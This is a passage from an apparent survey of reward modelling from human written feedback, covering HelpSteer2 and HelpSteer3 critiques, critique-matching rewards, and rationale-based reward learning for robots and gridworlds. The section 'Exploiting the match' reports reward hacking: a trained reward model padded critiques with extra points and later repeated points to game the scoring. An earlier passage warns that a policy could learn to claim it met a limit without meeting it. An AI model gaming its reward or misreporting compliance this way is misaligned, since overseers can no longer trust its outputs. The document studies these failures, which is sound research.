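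Wang and colleagues suspect that choosing between two responses in words is a harder task, because the model has to judge each response and then compare the results. GPT-4o and the untrained Llama model, which also judge this way, scored only 86.7 and 84.0. The format probably does lower scores somewhat. The bare-label model used it and ignored preference strength, so its closest counterpart is the plain Bradley–Terry model, which scored 1.5 points higher. But the format doesn't explain the further 1.9-point gap between the bare-label and full-justification models, since both used it.

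They offer a second explanation for this remaining gap, that a model learns why one response is better more effectively on its own than by copying human explanations. The scores are consistent with this, but also with the possibility that the justifications held useful information that this kind of training failed to extract.

One reason to suspect the training is that the loss counts every word of a justification equally. A justification has about 100 words, and the verdict usually depends on one of them, the number of the winning response. Most of the training therefore teaches the model to phrase things like an annotator, while the bare-label model is trained only on the verdict.

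The order of the text may also have caused trouble. More than half of the annotators gave the verdict only in their first sentence and then explained it, but the researchers moved it to the end so that the model would reason first. One sample justification in the guidelines opens by saying that Response 1 is slightly better, then praises the style of "the better response" and says that "it" gives additional facts about photosynthesis. This explanation assumes the choice has already been made, so with the first sentence moved to the end, the model would have to learn to praise "the better response" before deciding which one that is.

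Using full justifications instead of the bare label lowered scores by 6.0 points in Reasoning and about 2 points each in Safety and ordinary chat, but raised them by 2.2 points in Chat-Hard. Chat-Hard is the category most like the training data, whereas the researchers had filtered programming prompts out of HelpSteer2 because the annotators lacked the expertise. The Chat-Hard gain is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't fit the idea that written reasons are useless for the kind of response they describe. Using more justifications per pair also helped mainly in Chat-Hard, where the score rose from 71.7 to 82.2.

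Another possibility is that the justifications mostly repeated what the ratings already covered. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the justifications, and 78% were labelled as discussing helpfulness, 61% correctness, 30% coherence and 24% verbosity. Only 6% were labelled as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour. This isn't surprising, because the annotators had just rated the responses on five qualities, including the first four. Adding the other four ratings to helpfulness didn't improve the overall score either, perhaps because helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. The justifications could add detail, such as which fact was wrong, but RewardBench checks only whether the model chooses the better response.

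Wang and colleagues warn that a larger dataset, or one with more structured comments, could give a different result. Later models show that writing before judging doesn't have to lower accuracy. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list a generative reward model based on Llama-3.1-70B at 93.9 on RewardBench, the same score they give for NVIDIA's best model from 2024. The generative model was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of NVIDIA's justifications. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces the next dataset in the series, trains critique-writing models by reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

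The experiment is good evidence against training a model to imitate the free-form justifications in comments word by word. A developer could instead extract specific complaints from the comments or give them to the model as input, but the experiment didn't test either use.

### The disagreements that the filters removed

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-examined the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those that the filters had removed. They inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between the two helpfulness scores. In 24% of pairs, the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one saw more than a slight difference. In 15%, two annotators preferred opposite responses, each by at least two points.

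The researchers then read samples of the pairs that annotators disagreed about to find out why. In the HelpSteer2 sample, length played a part in 44% of pairs, formatting in 32%, errors in 24%, and ambiguous prompts and matters of taste in 22% each. A pair can have several causes, and the samples were small. In one example, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one response the chatbot describes what such a server does, and in the other it starts acting like one. Annotators who disagree about this pair haven't necessarily made a mistake.

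A comment would help most on these pairs, because the numbers show that people disagree but not what they disagree about. The justification experiment made little use of such comments. When Wang and colleagues trained on one justification per pair, they always chose one by an annotator who agreed with the overall result. The larger set included pairs that came out as ties, but the model had no information showing that two opposing justifications came from people with different tastes.

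Zhang and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's released reward model on another dataset, MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of responses. They measured whether the model gave the two responses closer rewards when the judges were divided than when they agreed. NVIDIA's model scored 0.400, where 0.5 is chance. This means that, given a random divided pair and a random agreed pair, the model gives the divided pair the larger gap in reward about 60% of the time. Filtering isn't the only cause, since conventional models trained on every individual HelpSteer2 rating also scored slightly below 0.5. Models that predict a range of ratings did better, scoring up to 0.648.

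### Results on later benchmarks

Liu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's best model scored 93.9 on RewardBench but only 63 to 77 on six newer benchmarks. GPT-4o, which they list among models that judge in words, scored seven points lower than NVIDIA's model on RewardBench but higher on four of the six newer benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested their justification models only on RewardBench, so the numerical models might not have kept their five-point lead on other benchmarks.

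One of the four is RM-Bench, the benchmark on style. In its easy items, the better response also has the more elaborate style. In its hard items, the worse response has the more elaborate style. According to figures reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), NVIDIA's model scored 92.2 on the easy items and 47.8 on the hard ones, slightly below the 50 expected from guessing.

In *RM-Bench* (2024), an older 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained to predict all five HelpSteer2 ratings scored lower on the easy items (81.0) but higher on the hard ones (56.1). In the original HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues argued that a model with a separate score for verbosity is less likely to confuse length with quality. The RM-Bench scores fit that argument, but the two models differ in too many ways to confirm it. If the argument is right, attribute ratings have a benefit that the RewardBench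 scores of 93.0 and 92.4 don't show.

A reward model can also overcome a weakness like this without comments or attribute ratings. Liu and colleagues trained models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on tens of millions of pairs that people and language models had checked, using no ratings, preference strengths or comments as training targets. One of these models, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 93.5 on the hard items.

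It is less clear how these types of feedback affect a policy, because Wang and colleagues did not train one with any of the justification models. When they trained a policy with their best reward model, the policy's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult questions graded by an AI judge, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Its answers on another test also grew from about 1,730 to 2,200 characters. Longer answers alone probably don't explain the gains, since its score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.1% to 57.6% even after the correction for length.

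## HelpSteer3: human critiques as a check on a reward model's reasons

Training a reward model to copy HelpSteer2's written reasons word by word gave lower scores than training it on verdicts alone. Researchers have since tried using such comments to guide a model that revises answers, or as a reference for checking the critique that a generative reward model writes before its verdict.

### A rating at the start of every comment

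Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, asked more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries to comment on chatbot responses in 2 to 10 sentences. Each comment had to begin "The response is [not/slightly/partially/mostly/perfectly] helpful", so it contains an overall rating on a five-point scale as well as a critique. Annotators could check facts online but couldn't use language models. Those who judged code needed experience in software engineering, so HelpSteer3 could include the programming prompts that HelpSteer2 had left out. The training data covers 81,642 responses, and the comments average about 440 characters.

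The researchers filtered out disagreement between ratings much as they had for HelpSteer2, so they chose which critiques to keep in the dataset based only on the opening phrase.

One prompt was only the words "Tourism marriage", and the response explained destination weddings in eight numbered points. Two annotators rated it mostly helpful and one rated it perfectly helpful. One of those who rated it mostly helpful complained that the point about "unique experiences" was too generic to include, and an editor can act on that complaint by deleting the point. The other gave only praise and didn't explain why the response was mostly rather than perfectly helpful.

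### Comments as instructions for revision

A separate group of annotators revised 14,461 of the responses to address the comments. NVIDIA's researchers then trained one model to write comments like the human ones and another to revise responses using those comments. Adding both models to a strong chat model raised its Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 87.0, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. The score reached 92.7, compared with 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview, when the system used eight drafts per prompt, 16 useful comments on each draft, and a newer model to select the final answer.

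Some of the gain could come from having a second try at the answer, so the researchers also trained a reviser that saw no comments. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, against 86.4 for a reviser that had the same training but saw comments. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the reviser without comments did better (67.4% to 64.4%). These gaps are small, but it makes sense that pointing out a mistake would help more with difficult code than with a simple answer, which can be improved without advice.

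The model that writes the comments learned by imitation, which worked badly for verdicts in HelpSteer2. Imitation may be good enough when the goal is the comment itself and no verdict depends on it.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

Developers now usually train generative reward models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human choice and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the quality of the critique. Ignoring the reasoning is less of a problem in mathematics, because a bad argument seldom leads to the right number. But a reward model has only two verdicts to choose from, so it can be right half the time by guessing.

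*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred response B because response A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but for its emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to claim that it has met a limit instead of meeting it.

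Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens. (They work at Alibaba and are not the NVIDIA team.) For their human critiques they cite *HelpSteer3-Preference*, in which annotators compared pairs of the HelpSteer3 responses and justified each choice in one or two sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each reward model's critique matched the human one. The result is a conditional probability:

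$$P(\text{critique flawed} \mid \text{verdict right})$$

The share of correct verdicts that came with a flawed critique was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1, a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. Gemini picked the better response in about 82% of HelpSteer3 pairs, so it was right with a flawed critique in about 21% of all pairs and right with a matching critique in about 61%.

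"Flawed" means only that the critique did not match the human one, so a critique that pointed out a different but real fault would count as flawed.

### A reward for matching the human critique

Wang and colleagues changed the reward so that a right verdict earns a bonus, $\lambda$, if the critique agrees with the human critique:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5 \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

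An answer in an invalid format gets −1. The bonus lies between 0 and 1, and $F_1$ is a standard measure of overlap. Suppose the model's critique has $g$ core points, the human's has $h$, and $m$ of them match. Precision is the share of the model's points that match, $m/g$, and recall is the share of the human's points that the model found, $m/h$. $F_1$ is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

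$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{g + h}$$

A second language model, GPT-5 mini, counts only the points strong enough to justify the choice on their own. To match, two points must mean the same thing and praise or fault the same response. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, that error is the only human point counted.

One of the paper's examples asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Response A lists several, including economic crisis and inequality. Response B blames mainly the weakness of Louis XVI. The human critique is that B is historically inaccurate and A is accurate, which gives one core point, a fatal error. The reward model correctly chose A, but it wrote that both responses were factually correct and that A covered more causes. The first row below is this critique, and the others are variations to show how the reward would change:

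| Core points in the model's critique | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A covers more causes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B is wrong about the main cause | 1 | 1 | 1 | $1 + \lambda$ |
| B is wrong about the main cause; A covers more causes | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | $1 + \lambda$ |
| B is wrong about the main cause; A covers more causes; A is better organised | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

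The model can therefore add one core point of its own here and keep the bonus, but adding a second would lose it. Unlike the HelpSteer2 experiment, this training doesn't reward the annotator's phrasing, so the model can make the same point in other words.

The training algorithm generates eight critiques of the same pair. It subtracts the average reward of the eight from each critique's reward, divides by their standard deviation, and makes critiques with a positive result more likely. Suppose that six verdicts are right and that two of these six come with a matching critique. If only the verdict is rewarded, all six get +0.58 and the two wrong ones get −1.73. With a bonus of 1 for a matching critique, the two matching critiques get +1.41 and the wrong verdicts get −1.41. The four right verdicts with flawed critiques get 0, so training no longer makes those critiques more likely.

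The bonus also makes easy pairs useful. If all eight verdicts are right, a reward based only on the verdict is the same for all of them, so the model learns nothing from the pair. With the bonus, it can still learn which critiques were better.

A critique with a wrong verdict gets no bonus, even if some of its points match those in the human critique. When Wang and colleagues removed this rule, the average benchmark score fell by 0.6 points, and later in training the critiques stopped getting closer to the human ones.

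### Predicting the reward where no human critique exists

Most preference datasets record only which response was chosen, with no human critique. To use them, the researchers trained an auxiliary model, MetaRM, to predict a numerical reward from the prompt, the two responses and the generated critique, without needing a human critique. They trained it on the pairs that do have human critiques, using the same squared-error loss as a regression reward model.

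On the other pairs, the known human choice still determines whether the verdict is right, and MetaRM supplies only the bonus. A right verdict gets a reward of at least 1, so the reward is 1.6 if MetaRM predicts 1.6 and 1 if it predicts 0.7. A wrong verdict gets 0 whatever MetaRM predicts.

MetaRM is first trained to score critiques written by the untrained reward model. The critiques change during training, and a fixed MetaRM would become less accurate on them. The reward model could then get bonuses for critiques that MetaRM overrates. So at every step, the researchers first update MetaRM on new critiques of the pairs with human references, then use it to score critiques of the other pairs.

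They tested this on HelpSteer3 data by hiding the human critiques for half of the pairs. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Reward on the pairs without human critiques | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Verdict and fixed MetaRM | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Verdict and updated MetaRM | 55.5 | 63.6 |

Updating MetaRM twice as fast and twice per step lowered the 7B model's score to 54.1. The 7B and 8B models come from different families, so the gap between the columns isn't an effect of size. In the top row, only half of the pairs had a bonus available. Wang and colleagues report that this mixture did worse than offering no bonus, which they attribute to the inconsistent rewards. With the updated MetaRM, using half of the human critiques gave results comparable to using all of them.

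### Gains over verdict-only training

The main experiment used 164,062 pairs, of which 36,255 (22%) had human critiques. The rest included mathematics, code and safety data. The 22% share was enough for the gains below. A smaller share might also be enough, but the researchers did not test one.

The fairest comparison is between two 7B models with the same data and settings, one trained on verdicts only and the other with the critique reward added. The critique reward raised scores on all seven benchmarks, with gains from 0.4 points on LitBench, which covers creative writing, to 3.2 on RewardBench 2. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the model trained with the critique reward, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. Verdict-only training averaged 61.6%, so the average gain is 1.9 points, not the 3.2 implied by the reported average.

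That is a modest improvement, and a generative model isn't necessarily the best choice at this size, since a conventional 8B reward model averaged 68.7% in the same comparison. The researchers' 32B model averaged 73.0%, beating a conventional 70B model (71.8%) and two 32B generative models trained on verdicts (70.1% and 70.4%), but those two generative models had different training data.

The effect on a policy was larger. Wang and colleagues trained the same policy for 100 steps with each of the two 7B reward models, then had four AI judges, and no people, compare the answers. On average the judges preferred the policy trained with the critique-based model in 52.3% of comparisons and the other in 39.4%, and the rest were ties. All four favoured the critique-trained policy, by 5 to 23 points. Its answers were also shorter, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length.

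The critique-trained model's critiques also had a larger vocabulary, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on the validation set, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only model. It wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. A larger vocabulary doesn't make a critique accurate, but "comprehensive" is uninformative praise because it fits almost any long answer.

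Wang, Liu and colleagues found similar benefits with a stricter reward. They used GPT-5 to split HelpSteer3's human reasons into separate points, then scored how well the model's reasons matched them. The reward is this match score if the model's verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a right verdict with no matching reasons also earns 0. The match score is higher when the matching reasons come earlier in the model's list. If the human gave two reasons and the model's first and third reasons match them, the score is $(1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$. If its second and third match, the score is $(1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58$.

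Compared with verdict-only training, the combined reward raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on RM-Bench, to 87.1%, and by 7 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with checkable answers, to 82.0%. Verdict-only training had made the model's reasons less like the human ones over time. The combined reward reversed this trend, and the share of reasons in the human critiques that the model also gave rose from 25% to 37%.

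### Can a language model recognise a good critique?

All of these gains depend on a language model matching critiques correctly. Wang and colleagues checked this on 49 critiques, which they labelled by hand as correct or incorrect:

| Judge | Critiques judged correctly without the human critique | With the human critique, by $F_1$ on core points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
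| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

Every judge did much better when it had the human critique to compare against. This is some of the most direct evidence so far that human comments contain information a strong language model doesn't supply on its own.

But 49 is a small sample. GPT-5 mini, which did the matching during training, got 42 right, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 73% to 93%. Most of the critiques may also have been flawed. GPT-4o mini got only 13 right, far fewer than guessing would be expected to give, so it probably approved nearly every critique when most were flawed. If so, rejecting every critique would score about 36 of 49, which makes 42 less impressive. At the measured accuracy, GPT-5 mini mislabels about one critique in seven, and the researchers name this as a cause of unstable training.

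The share of right verdicts with flawed critiques also depends heavily on how researchers define a match. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate the same share for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3 and get 12.4%, less than half of the 26.1%. They had Gemini 3 Pro merge the annotators' reasons into one reference critique and then judge whether the model's critique captured its main reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues count individual points instead, and find that even the best models recover only about 40% of the points humans made. Swapping the judge under the same rule hardly changed their scores, so the rule seems to matter more than the model that applies it. Each of these percentages is therefore better for comparing reward models than for estimating how often a model's reasons are bad.

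### Exploiting the match

A measure that works on a fixed sample can still fail as a reward. Wang and colleagues first tried recall as the reward. When Gemini compared all points rather than only the core ones, recall was correct on 46 of the 49 critiques, the highest accuracy of any method. But recall doesn't fall when a critique includes points the human never made, so the reward model learned to write far too many points, since some were bound to match. Its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell.

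$F_1$ removes this incentive because extra points lower precision. But after long training, the model began exploiting another weakness in the scoring by repeating the same point. The researchers then instructed the matching model to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a score of zero. They noticed both tricks because benchmark scores or verdict accuracy fell, and a trick that left these unchanged would be harder to notice.

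### What a short human critique leaves out

The annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* wrote only 10 to 50 words per choice. If response B contains three serious errors and the annotator mentions one, a reward model that reports all three has a precision of one third and loses the bonus. It would score higher by reporting only the error the annotator was most likely to notice. The reward may therefore work better for mistakes that people readily spot than for ones that take an expert an hour to find.

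The written reason may also differ from what actually swayed the annotator, which the PRISM dataset can help investigate. People in other regions or cultures may have different reasons for the same choice, and Wang and colleagues warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not apply to them.

### Machine-written critiques

A developer could avoid collecting human critiques by having a language model write the reference critiques. Lai and colleagues did this for most of their training data. Where a dataset recorded only the human choice, they told Gemini 3 Pro which response had won and asked it to explain why. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the existing human reviews into a reference. The model being trained receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and its critique agrees with the reference, and 0 otherwise.

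| 14B model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Right verdicts with flawed critiques | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% |
| Verdict-only training | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% |
| Verdict and critique | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% |

Training on verdicts alone made the verdicts slightly better and the critiques worse, which supports the worry that it teaches a model to reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. Training that also checked the critiques improved both. On a third benchmark, PPE-Preference, accuracy was the same with either kind of training, and for an 8B model the accuracy gains were below one point on every benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference critiques and graded the results, so part of the drop in flawed critiques may reflect a model learning to argue as Gemini does.

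Lai and colleagues also show why the critiques might matter when training a policy. They trained the same policy with each of two existing reward models, whose accuracy on HelpSteer3 was almost equal (74.1% and 74.7%). The policy kept improving with the first and collapsed with the second, although its reward rose steadily both times. The first model gave flawed critiques for 40.0% of its correct verdicts, and the second for 59.0%. This evidence is only suggestive, because two reward models can differ in many other ways.

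The R-Align results make it harder to credit human comments for the gains in this section. A reward model might improve because its reasons are checked against a reference, whether a person or a machine wrote it. To settle this, researchers would need to train two reward models on the same pairs, one with human references and one with machine-written ones. None of the three teams reports such a test. Wang and colleagues accept that human critiques may prove unnecessary.

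The strongest reason to expect a difference is that a model can only infer why a person chose one response over the other. On PPE-Preference, where the labels come from human choices, Gemini 3 Pro picked the same response as the person only 62.7% of the time. For more than a third of the pairs, it had to write a convincing explanation for a choice that differed from its own. Some of those human choices were probably careless, and a comment from the person might have exposed the mistake. Others may have had a good reason that only the person could have supplied.

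## Robots and gridworlds: comments that name what mattered

Suppose someone is teaching a robot arm to pick up a box big enough to hold toys. The teacher watches pairs of recordings, called trajectories, and chooses the better one in each pair. One trajectory always shows the arm picking up a large red box, the other shows it picking up a small blue box, and the teacher always chooses the large red box. A reward model can predict every choice from colour alone. If the robot later finds a large blue box next to a small red one, the model may give a higher reward to picking up the small one.

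Colour and size are perfectly correlated here, as length and detail were in the earlier example, so more comparisons of the same kind won't separate them. A human would know from the comment "because the box is larger" that size was what mattered. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* to introduce a method that lets a reward model learn from the comment too. They tested it in simulation, where researchers set the true reward and can check what the model has learned.

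### Turning a reason into a direction

The method, ReCouPLe, represents trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers of the same length, which can be pictured as arrows in a space with many dimensions. An existing language model turns the task description into the arrow $\theta$ and the rationale into the arrow $\psi$. A second network, the encoder, turns each trajectory $\tau$ into an arrow $\phi(\tau)$. Training changes only the encoder. The reward is the product of the trajectory and task arrows:

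$$r(\tau) = \phi(\tau)^\top \theta$$

ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's arrow into a part that points along the rationale and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

This also splits the reward into $r_\parallel$, the part the rationale explains, and $r_\perp$, the part it doesn't mention. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss only to $r_\parallel$, so $r_\parallel$ has to account for the person's choice by itself.

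The strict version of the method also adds $(r_\perp(\tau_A) - r_\perp(\tau_B))^2$ to the loss, which penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the unmentioned part. The looser version allows a difference but trains the model to make the gap in $r_\parallel$ larger. Both versions limit how much of the total reward $r_\parallel$ can supply, so that the model keeps some information the rationale left out.

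Here is a small example with two dimensions, where $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$:

| What the encoder detects | Large red box | Small blue box | Ordinary loss | Loss on $r_\parallel$ | Strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0.26 | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| Size | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

The ordinary loss is low in both rows, so minimising it does little to make the model use size rather than colour. The other two columns clearly favour size.

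But the table assumes that the encoder already places size along the rationale's direction. Training on a single task doesn't guarantee this, because the encoder has not yet learned what "larger" looks like and could place redness there instead. Hwang and colleagues therefore trained on several tasks with the same rationale. The larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it in a bin. Size along the shared direction gives the right answer in both tasks, but redness would give the wrong answer in one of them. A model trained on the same tasks without rationales can instead learn to favour red for one task description and blue for the other.

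### What happens when the colours change

No person gave feedback in these experiments. The researchers paired recordings of a simulated robot handling the larger cube with recordings of it handling the smaller one, always labelled the larger cube as preferred, and attached the rationale "the cube is larger". After training, they swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still preferred the larger cube. The scores below are averages across tasks, for models that received either the cubes' measurements or camera images:

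| Training | Measurements, 2 tasks | Measurements, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Comparisons and a separate score for the rationale | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

With images and two tasks, the model trained only on comparisons preferred the larger cube 16.7% of the time in the picking task, so it was mostly choosing by colour. The strict version preferred the larger cube 70.7% of the time.

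The rationales helped much less when the models had measurements and four tasks. Adding two tasks raised the comparison-only score from 71.0% to 86.4%, almost as high as ReCouPLe's, so varied examples can partly replace comments. How training uses the rationale also matters, since adding a separate score for it didn't help at all with measurements.

ReCouPLe didn't need a rationale for every pair. The strict version scored 78.3% on the picking task with rationales on only a quarter of the pairs, compared with 82.0% when every pair had one. Replacing the single rationale sentence with 16 paraphrases, such as "cube is bigger", raised the score to 86.7%.

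Hwang and colleagues also tested transfer to a new task in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. They trained on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it past a wall, then tested on lifting it without a wall. The rationales varied this time (for example, "lifts puck cleanly"), and the researchers usually picked one that accounted for a large share of the difference in reward. Accuracy on the new task rose from 54.7% with comparisons alone to 62.7% with the looser version and 66.3% with the strict one. This is a limited success, since guessing gives 50% and the test had only 100 pairs.

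When they made the background colour misleading in two of these tasks, the looser version did best, with 79.3% and 90.0%, against 36.7% and 22.7% for comparisons alone. The strict penalty suits a dataset in which one reason explains every choice, because when there are several reasons, it can remove important differences that a particular rationale didn't mention.

### Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant

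In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use the reason a person gives for a preference to create new comparisons. If someone prefers a large red box to a small blue one and mentions only size, the researchers assume colour didn't matter and swap the colours. This adds a comparison the original data lacked, in which a large blue box is preferred to a small red one. If two objects differ in six features and the person mentions one, swapping the other five in every combination adds 31 comparisons.

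The researchers tested this with 36 people who judged mushrooms with features such as colour, smell and weight. Training on comparisons of whole mushrooms and of single features, together with descriptions of what mattered, took fewer examples than training on whole-mushroom comparisons alone. The advantage was greatest when few features affected the reward. The people who wrote descriptions didn't take significantly longer, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. The researchers gave participants the scoring rules, so the study shows that people can report a rule they've been given, which is easier than explaining their own taste.

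The assumption that unmentioned features don't matter is more plausible for Peng and colleagues' data than for the Yelp reviews, whose writers often left out attributes that mattered to them. Peng and colleagues asked people which features decided their choice, while Yelp reviewers wrote about whatever they liked. People are less likely to leave out a feature that matters to them when they have been asked for all the important ones.

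### From sentiment to weights

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had earlier proposed a general way to infer a person's weights from ordinary comments. They reduce a comment to a sentiment $\zeta$, which is a positive or negative number, and a list $\mathbf{f}$ that records which features the comment refers to. If $\mathbf{w}$ contains the person's weights, the model assumes

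$$\zeta = \mathbf{f}^\top \mathbf{w} + \text{noise}$$

This is linear regression with sentiment in place of a rating. The wording of the comment determines which features go into $\mathbf{f}$:

| Type of comment | Example | Features in $\mathbf{f}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | Those of everything the learner just did |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | Those of the suggested alternative |
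| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | Only those named |

Suppose a learner collects two blue squares and three pink triangles, and the teacher responds with general praise that has a sentiment of +17. Starting from weights of zero, the model's update gives blue squares a weight of about 12.6 and pink triangles about 18.9, because the learner collected more triangles. If the teacher instead writes that blue squares are valuable, with a sentiment of +13, only the weight for blue squares changes, to about 12.7. General praise has the same weakness as a thumbs-up, which is that it doesn't identify which objects the teacher valued.

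The researchers first had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player collected coloured shapes and the other, who knew their values, sent advice. They then had 148 more people teach three automated learners. A learner that used the model above scored 34.7% of the maximum, and a neural network trained on the earlier games scored 35.0%. The third learner used the model above but also assumed that a feature mentioned without any sentiment is good and that unmentioned features aren't worth pursuing. It scored 42.8%, close to human learners' 44.3%, though the humans could also see their scores.

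These results come from real conversations, including some with teachers who misunderstood the game or sent irrelevant messages. The researchers again chose the values themselves. Two of the three learners, including the best one, recognised features from a short list of words for colours and shapes. Such a list would be hard to write for most other tasks. The third learner, a neural network, instead learned to interpret comments from the earlier games.

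### Comments as labels for individual states

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) replaces the word list with a language model. In the main experiment, a policy had to follow a particular path across a gridworld, a common test environment made up of squares. Participants could see the path and commented on each attempt. GPT-4o received the comment, the policy's route, and the positions of landmarks such as a clock. It returned a list of squares (the environment's states), labelling each one 1 if the comment implied it was on the path and 0 if not.

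The reward model starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every square. One positive label raises the estimate to 0.75, and a later negative label returns it to 0.5. The policy then takes the route with the highest total. A comment such as "Go above the clock" can raise the estimate for a square the policy has never visited, which a rating of the route the policy took can't do.

The 26 participants were mostly university students. Each run had four rounds of feedback:

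| Feedback | Runs | Policies that followed the path exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, with writing instructions | 51 | 25.5% |
| Comments, without instructions | 45 | 0% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 56 | 0% |
| Comments on overall quality only | 41 | 0% |
| Correct label for every visited square (simulated) | 50 | 25.0% |

The instructions told people to name steps or places and to avoid referring to earlier attempts or to the path itself. Without these instructions, one participant wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but GPT-4o had no information about the path or the star. On average, policies trained on comments without instructions strayed from the path about as much as those trained on comparisons (p = 0.55). With instructions, comments did significantly better than comparisons, and a single comment reduced the error by 42%.

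This is good evidence that people can supply useful comments if they know what the system can interpret. It doesn't show that comments save effort, because the experiment equalised the number of judgements, not the time they took. The comments averaged about 17 words, while each comparison required a single choice.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also report success with as few as 10 comments in two harder simulated tasks, but one of the researchers wrote these comments. A robot arm reaching for a target earned 40% more reward after 10 comments. On a Rubik's cube, 10 comments led the policy to produce an orange X on the front face, while 10 comparisons did not meaningfully improve it.

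The first comment on the cube described the goal as an orange X, with orange squares on both diagonals. This gives far more information than a comparison, but it is close to a full definition of the task. People who judge chat answers often can't define what they want that precisely.

### Reasons that are incomplete, vague or wrong

A reason can identify a feature without showing how much it matters compared with others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied this with a robot that had already learned from imperfect demonstrations. Before each comparison, the system can display a message asking the user to focus on a feature the demonstrations left unclear, such as the robot's distance from a person.

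In a study with 12 people, these messages made the learned reward more accurate and the comparisons easier to answer. The researchers told the system which features were unclear, so the study didn't test whether the system could find them itself. The result suggests that a well-chosen question can sometimes replace a written comment. But in simulations with one unclear feature, performance rose at first and then fell as the system asked more questions, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. One participant also reported being unsure how much priority to give the feature.

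In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a language model interprets a vague instruction such as "Stay away" by comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest route. If the demonstration bends around a laptop, the instruction probably refers to the laptop. If it avoids several objects, the language model returns several interpretations. The system then penalises the reward model for responding to features that seem irrelevant. If the language model has misinterpreted the instruction, this does less damage than deleting those features would.

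Another safeguard is to have several language models interpret the same comment. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues did this with five models, 84% of the labels that all five produced were correct, compared with 43% of those that only one produced.

A clear but false reason is harder to detect. If a person chooses a box for its colour but says they chose it for its size, ReCouPLe's strict version will learn to ignore the real cause. Hwang and colleagues assume that rationales are reliable, and they derived their synthetic rationales directly from the true reward.

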